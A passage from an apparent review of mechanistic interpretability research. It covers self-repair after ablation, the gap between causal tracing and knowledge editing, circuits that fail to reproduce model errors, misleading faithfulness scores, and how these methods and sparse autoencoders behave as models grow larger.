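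Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer add more to the leading token's logit. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit at middle layers. These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

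Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed number.

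Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from layer normalisation alone. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.3 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.306, or about −0.11, so the head looks roughly a third as important as its contribution of 0.3 implies.

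Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, accounted for all of the repair in the recipient task. They ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. Another 0.32 came from heads that suppress a name the model is already predicting, because they had less to suppress after the ablation. The remaining 0.14 came from normalisation. When they removed a contribution of 0.5 logits in Pythia models, the 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, but the 12-billion-parameter model was still left with a loss of about 0.38 logits.

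The suppressing heads are an example of a more general explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate were already working against the ablated one. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value on the opposite statement. A later neuron's contribution to the verdict was approximately

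E(λ) = own + γλ

A neuron with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is removed and 2.5 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the first two cases might conclude that the neuron's behavior had changed to compensate for the missing signal, but its contribution is the same linear function of the signal in all three cases.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the counts don't apply to neurons in general. The result explains why zero, mean and resample ablation give different results. Each sets λ to a different value, and that value can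 change from prompt to prompt.

Components also oppose each other without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

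### Where facts are stored and where edits work

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a researcher who has found the layer that stores a fact should edit that layer to change the fact. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the embedding of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knew the city. Then they restored the normal MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured

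(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

where p is the probability of the right answer. With "Seattle", the normal probability was 0.923 and the noisy one 0.001. A set of layers that brought it back to 0.46 would score about 0.5.

The edits used ROME, which slightly changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If facts were easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work better in layers with higher tracing scores. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to only 94.8 percent.

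ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation to explain within a layer. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task that closely matched causal tracing: the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. Tracing scores predicted success on this task, but much less well than the choice of layer did.

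Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME changes the matrix W to

W + a bᵀ

where b responds to the subject and a pushes the model towards the new answer. This can work in any layer where the subject is recognisable and later layers can read a, whether or not the old fact is stored there. They prove that for every patch along one direction of an MLP layer, there is an edit of this form with the same effect on the layer's output at that token. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the recalled fact, although patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Equally, a failure to find a fact in a layer does not mean that an edit there will fail.

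### Circuits and the model's mistakes

More than one circuit may be able to do a task when the rest of the network is ablated, as the competing circuits in GPT-2 small showed. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit with a high faithfulness score also reproduces the model's mistakes.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts for the recipient task. Zhang and colleagues used mean ablation to compare the circuit found by hand with circuits from three automated methods. They tested the circuits on all 884 of these prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right.

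| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

These circuits give the right answer on most prompts where GPT-2 fails, so they are better described as accounts of how the task can be done than of what GPT-2 does. Because GPT-2 rarely fails, the hand-found circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8 percent of all prompts, and a single measure of agreement would hide this difference.

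The gap also appears outside GPT-2 and on tasks with more errors. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 1 percent of Gemma-2 2B's connections reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's right answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. Some of the gap arises because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and a small disturbance can change an uncertain answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers of similar certainty, several gaps on the science questions shrank or disappeared, but those on the recipient task remained.

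They then looked for the parts missing from the circuit found by hand. They restored 63 head outputs at particular positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. With random additions of the same kind, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3 percent.

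Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with its value for the word "snack" on the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had newly reproduced an error. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of them. In the original account, the object plays no part in choosing the name, so this influence would have been hard to discover by studying only successes.

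### Averages that hide opposite effects

Averages can also mislead when an intervention helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Suppose ablating a head lowers the right answer's logit by 1 on 80 prompts and raises it by 1 on the other 20. The average drop is 0.6. From that number alone, a researcher would conclude that the head supports the right answer and miss the 20 prompts where it lowers the right answer's logit.

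*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes two real cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the whole recipient task, but its activations showed it was involved only when the names came in one order. In the second, researchers added a vector to a model's activations to steer its answers about gun rights. The average answer moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a substantial share of individual answers moved the opposite way.

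The note recommends reporting the variance with the average. It also warns against removing inputs until the variance looks small, or testing many possible causes of the variation until one fits. A graph of the effect on each input would show the two groups in the example of 80 and 20 prompts, which the average and variance alone might not.

### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score may mean passing over a good one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated search methods 30 times each on several tasks and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. On four tasks in pretrained language models, they scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. They then checked which circuit in each pair did better on 100 new prompts, mostly by how often it gave the model's own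 answer. The table shows how often the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts.

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resample ablation, choosing the worse circuit lowered performance by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. This is one or two prompts out of 100, so some of these reversals could be chance. The test on new prompts also used resample ablation, which probably favours scores that use it too. But the losses could be much larger with zero ablation, averaging almost 12 points for Edge-SP. Using several scores didn't solve the problem either, because three different scores sometimes all ranked the worse circuit higher.

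Geng and colleagues blame the ablation itself. A circuit's components still receive input from the rest of the network, and ablation replaces that input with abnormal values. A circuit that is robust to abnormal input can then score higher than one that better reproduces the model's behaviour.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs with persistent reversals and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that made the better circuit score higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the connection groups was enough. The search tried up to 50 sets per pair and might also have reversed some correct rankings, so 96 percent is not an estimate of how often abnormal input causes the reversals. The results do show that small changes outside the circuits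 can determine which one scores higher.

### Which checks remain informative

Because self-repair usually hides damage, a large effect from an ablation is more informative than a small one, provided that ablating random components of similar size has less effect. A small effect could mean that the component is unimportant or that it has a backup. Patching in both directions can help distinguish these cases. If restoring a head has a large effect and corrupting it has almost none, other components can probably do the same job. If the two effects are nearly equal, the result depends little on the state of the other components, at least for that pair of texts.

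Changing an activation in several steps gives more information than deleting it. A component that always opposes another will respond gradually, while one that takes over only after a failure should respond suddenly at some point. The steps should stay within the range of activations that occur on real texts, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line relationship did not hold outside that range.

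A successful patch isn't enough to show that the network uses a direction found by training. Patching the whole component and removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers both take little compute, and these checks exposed the false direction in GPT-2. Repeating the search on a network with random weights gives a baseline for what the search finds when the network has learned nothing.

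The most informative tests of a circuit are ones it could fail while still doing the task well. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers, at several circuit sizes, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. Correctly predicting a new mistake by the model, as the bracket-counting circuit did, is even stronger evidence, because there would be no reason to expect the same mistake from a circuit that had merely learned to solve the task.

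## What model size changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. That could happen because explaining a larger model takes more computation, takes more human work, or produces wrong explanations more often. Only the third would make the methods less reliable, and it has the weakest evidence of the three.

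### Computation

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. About half of these run from a later layer to an earlier one and can't be connections. If ablating each remaining virtual weight and measuring the result took a millisecond, testing them all on a single text would take about 14,000 years. Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features, and even one billion would give over a thousand times as many pairs.

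Attribution graphs avoid most of this work because the 235 or so features active at one token in Haiku form only about 55,000 pairs. But a graph covers only one prompt, and other pairs may matter on other prompts.

Trained lenses have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Because a tuned lens has d² + d trained numbers, doubling a model's width d roughly quadruples the size of each lens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* introduces OmniLens, which restricts the trained matrix to the form

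I + (α/r) B A

where I leaves the activation unchanged, A has r rows, B has r columns and α is a fixed number. This needs only 2dr + d trained numbers. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, a lens shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to about half a million. Earlier trained lenses had covered models of up to 20 billion parameters. With OmniLens, the researchers trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, six for each layer and two more. They also ran eight training steps on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which is enough to show that the training works on available hardware but not that the finished lenses would be accurate.

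The smaller lenses can give different readings from full-sized ones. In GPT-2 small, where the researchers trained both kinds, the top predictions matched 89 percent of the time in the last layer but only 57 percent in the first. They could not train full-sized lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model, so nobody knows how often the two kinds would differ there.

Sparse autoencoders also take longer to train for larger models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 of them for each of three models on two graphics processors, which took about 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B, 37 for Qwen2.5 3B and 60 for Gemma 2 9B. Training took more than twice as long for Qwen2.5 3B as for the slightly smaller Gemma 2 2B, so parameter count is only a rough guide to training time.

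Complete public collections are much larger projects. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15 percent as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B took, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters, many times more than the Gemma models themselves have.

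Cross-layer transcoders grow especially fast with depth, because they need a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers that a feature can read from and write to. A model with 20 layers needs 210 of these matrices, and Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, would need 1,953. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe code whose computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Researchers tracing the 27B model with the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders have to use a separate one for each layer, which usually means following longer chains of features.

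### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of how much human work it takes to analyze a large model. It examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions chose the right letter 25 and 26 percent of the time, no better than guessing among four options. The largest version was right 68 percent of the time, so researchers could not have studied this skill in the smaller ones.

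Lieberum and colleagues first measured how much each component adds directly to the correct letter's logit, compared with the average for the four letters. Of the 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 blocks supplied 80 percent of the total positive effect. When they patched these 45 components from one question into another, the model usually chose the letter that was correct for the first question, so the standard methods still worked at this size.

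The heads fell roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. A second group attends about equally to all four letters, and heads in a third group attend mostly to one fixed letter. The fourth group attends to the final few tokens and may amplify a decision that the model has already made.

The researchers then investigated which features the correct letter heads use. They reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads worse at selecting letters. In one head they plotted, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer. This suggested that the heads represent an item's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, they should work equally well with other labels.

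| Change to the question | Result with the three-dimensional version |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introduction | Almost no change |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | A third to a half of the effect remained |
| Numbers instead of letters | The heads did not seem to contribute |

The last result is hard to interpret because Chinchilla itself did badly when the options were labelled with numbers. With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. The description "item number" is therefore partly correct, but the heads also depend on the particular letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, and warned that it would not reliably predict what the heads do with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

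Much of the circuit remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them, possibly because later layers reduced the change. The results for individual letters were also confusing, perhaps because of backup components. Most of the 13 MLP blocks favoured one or two letters, but the researchers did not study the neurons inside them. They also deliberately left out how Chinchilla identifies the right answer. The later attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku did not explain this step either for the question about World War II.

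None of these problems is specific to large models. Labels that fail on new inputs and components that compensate for one another also appear in GPT-2. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so researchers can't compare the circuit across model sizes to see whether the explanation became less accurate with size.

### Tasks with many steps

A multiple-choice question needs only one token as an answer, but an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions and observing the results, may make thousands of predictions, each depending on the ones before. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6 percent of 2,071 steps, it chose an action not on the list, often one involving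 a search box the page did not have.

A linear probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote the first token of its answer. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones. But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the direction depends on the format as well as the error.

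Finding a circuit was harder. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened or weakened groups of heads and MLP blocks, but the best combination corrected only 8.9 percent of the invented actions. Some changes to single components caused errors, but these were often meaningless strings, unlike the plausible actions the model normally invents. A component that causes errors when altered does not necessarily cause the errors that occur naturally.

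Activation patching needs two texts that differ in one relevant way, like the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. To create such a pair for the agent, the researchers removed its chosen action from the list. The agent then invented an action only 38 percent of the time, and once it took a different action, the two runs could no longer be compared. The agent's source of information also varied. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value earlier in the task and could recover it from the record of its past actions when the researchers corrupted the list.

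This model has only 7 billion parameters, so the difficulty can't be due to unusual size. The difficulty is evidence that long tasks with changing inputs are hard to explain with methods designed for short, matched prompts. Aghzal and colleagues also tried public sparse autoencoders and found no interpretable features that guided the invented actions. They note that an autoencoder mainly captures what is common in its training text, which may include few agent tasks.

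### Circuits in small and large models

To find out whether size itself causes errors, researchers have to apply the same method to models of different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It searched for circuits for four tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, choosing "he" or "she", making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a war's end date with a year later than its start. Every circuit had to achieve at least 80 percent of the full model's performance.

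For the recipient task, the researchers worked out the algorithm in Pythia-160M. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on this information, and a last group copies the other name or suppresses the repeated one. The researchers then measured how much of the effect at each step came from these kinds of heads in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last group. Individual heads changed roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

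This is good evidence that a circuit found in a small model can help explain a larger one. But the measures came from the small model's algorithm, so they could miss steps that only the larger models perform. Tigges and colleagues did find that the larger models, unlike the circuit in Pythia-160M, use heads that detect duplicate tokens.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP blocks in a circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. A larger circuit takes more work to understand but isn't necessarily less accurate. Larger models have more heads overall, so a circuit can grow while remaining the same share of the network. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required. They expect that harder tasks might show different trends.

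Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that attention head design matters more than model size. Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80 percent of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took in Pythia.

| Model | Naming the recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts this model knows | Facts all three models know |
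|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |

The last two columns show how much the choice of task can affect the result. When Venkatesh tested each model on the facts it knew, the number of heads fell from 135 to 4 as model size increased. When every model was tested on the same 84 facts, the number fell to 50 and then rose to 93. Larger models know more facts, and the extra ones are probably harder, so the first comparison varies difficulty as well as size. The first entry for repeated sequences isn't informative either, because Pythia-160M can't do that task.

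Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters needed only one ablation on the recipient task and two to six on repeated sequences. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 28 query heads share four sets, so disabling one set affects seven heads. Each ablation therefore removes more in Qwen than in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, where it could be doing something every task needs. Venkatesh's controls can't rule this out because they were heads in other layers. The results show that circuits do not always become more spread out with size. They don't establish that attention design is the reason, because Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data and tokens, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

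### Features and labels

Layer depth may explain why OpenAI's description scores drop with model size, and larger dictionaries may explain why the gap between trained and random Pythia models narrows, so neither result is clear evidence that explanations get worse in larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the dictionary the same size, but it may then cover less of a larger model.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives a more specific reason why features can be unreliable. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders of the same design on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They retrained each autoencoder from different random starting values and checked whether its 50 most important features reappeared. A feature was important if removing it from the reconstruction made the model's predictions much worse.

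| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Important features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% |

The share that reappeared hardly changed with model size in Pythia, rose in Gemma, and fell in Llama, to 38 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. Across all ten models, the share tended to be lower when more of the activations' variance lay along a single direction (r = −0.93). This direction comes from massive activations, a few extremely large values that occur mainly at particular token positions.

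One strong direction makes an autoencoder's features unstable because different combinations of features can reconstruct it equally well. For example, an autoencoder can reconstruct the vector (10, 0) using one feature with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10. It can do this just as well using two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would also work. If training limits only the number of active features, it may choose a different combination each time.

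Removing one feature of the pair leaves about 6.67 or −6.67 in the second coordinate, which should be zero. The model's predictions may then get much worse, which makes the feature look important. Delisle and Tan found that this loss of cancellation accounted for 88 to 100 percent of the damage in the four models they checked. A penalty on the total size of the activations favours the single feature, because its activations total 10, compared with 16.7 for the pair. With this penalty, the share of important features that reappeared in GPT-2 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent.

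The dominant direction can also make a poor reconstruction look excellent. If it holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

error on everything else ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

For Qwen2.5 7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction, so comparing models by explained variance can be misleading. The choice of layer also matters. In Pythia-1.4B, the important features were less stable than the rest in earlier layers but not in the final one.

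Delisle and Tan used larger dictionaries for models with wider residual streams, but Karne (2026) used 16,384 features for each of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne compared the features that were active on the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and found a similar pattern of overlap at all three sizes. In the 27B model, an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, which suggests that some features follow meaning across languages.

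The labels generalised less well. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation, and kept those whose labels described content. These features failed to activate on Serbian translations up to four times as often as on reworded English. Four is probably an overestimate, because Karne used English to select the features. Comparing Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters avoids this problem. The features failed to activate on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the words were identical. Karne tested the labels only in the 27B model, where they were clearly unreliable, so the experiment can't show whether labels for the smaller models are better.

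### Vision networks and models designed to be readable

A larger network could have room to give every feature its own unit, which would make units easier to label. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, describes the opposite hypothesis, that larger models store more features in superposition, which would make the features harder to separate.

The largest human experiment on this question used image networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more.

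With natural images, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for most networks, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither larger networks nor more training images improved the results, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Two of the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network in the test. But the networks differed in architecture and training as well as size, so this isn't evidence that size made the units harder to understand.

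Scores dropped sharply when the two new images were less extreme examples, as expected from the problems with top-ten lists. The experiment also didn't test what the networks use the units for. Even the largest of these networks is smaller than GPT-2 small, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

Interpretability can improve with size if developers build it into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models with an added module that represents their computation in terms of concepts. All four of the paper's interpretability measures improved as training computation increased a thousandfold. The researchers extrapolated from smaller models to estimate the prediction loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats. The interpretability measures apply to models with the added module, so the results provide little evidence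 about how well an ordinary transformer can be explained after training.

### Evidence from frontier models

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the methods can find useful structure in commercial models. But the models' sizes are undisclosed and their weights are unavailable, so outside researchers can't plot error against model size or repeat the experiments. The largest open model had 7 billion parameters in the circuit comparisons and 70 billion in the feature comparisons. *Not All Attention Is Equal* lists the reliability and completeness of automated circuit discovery in frontier models as open questions.
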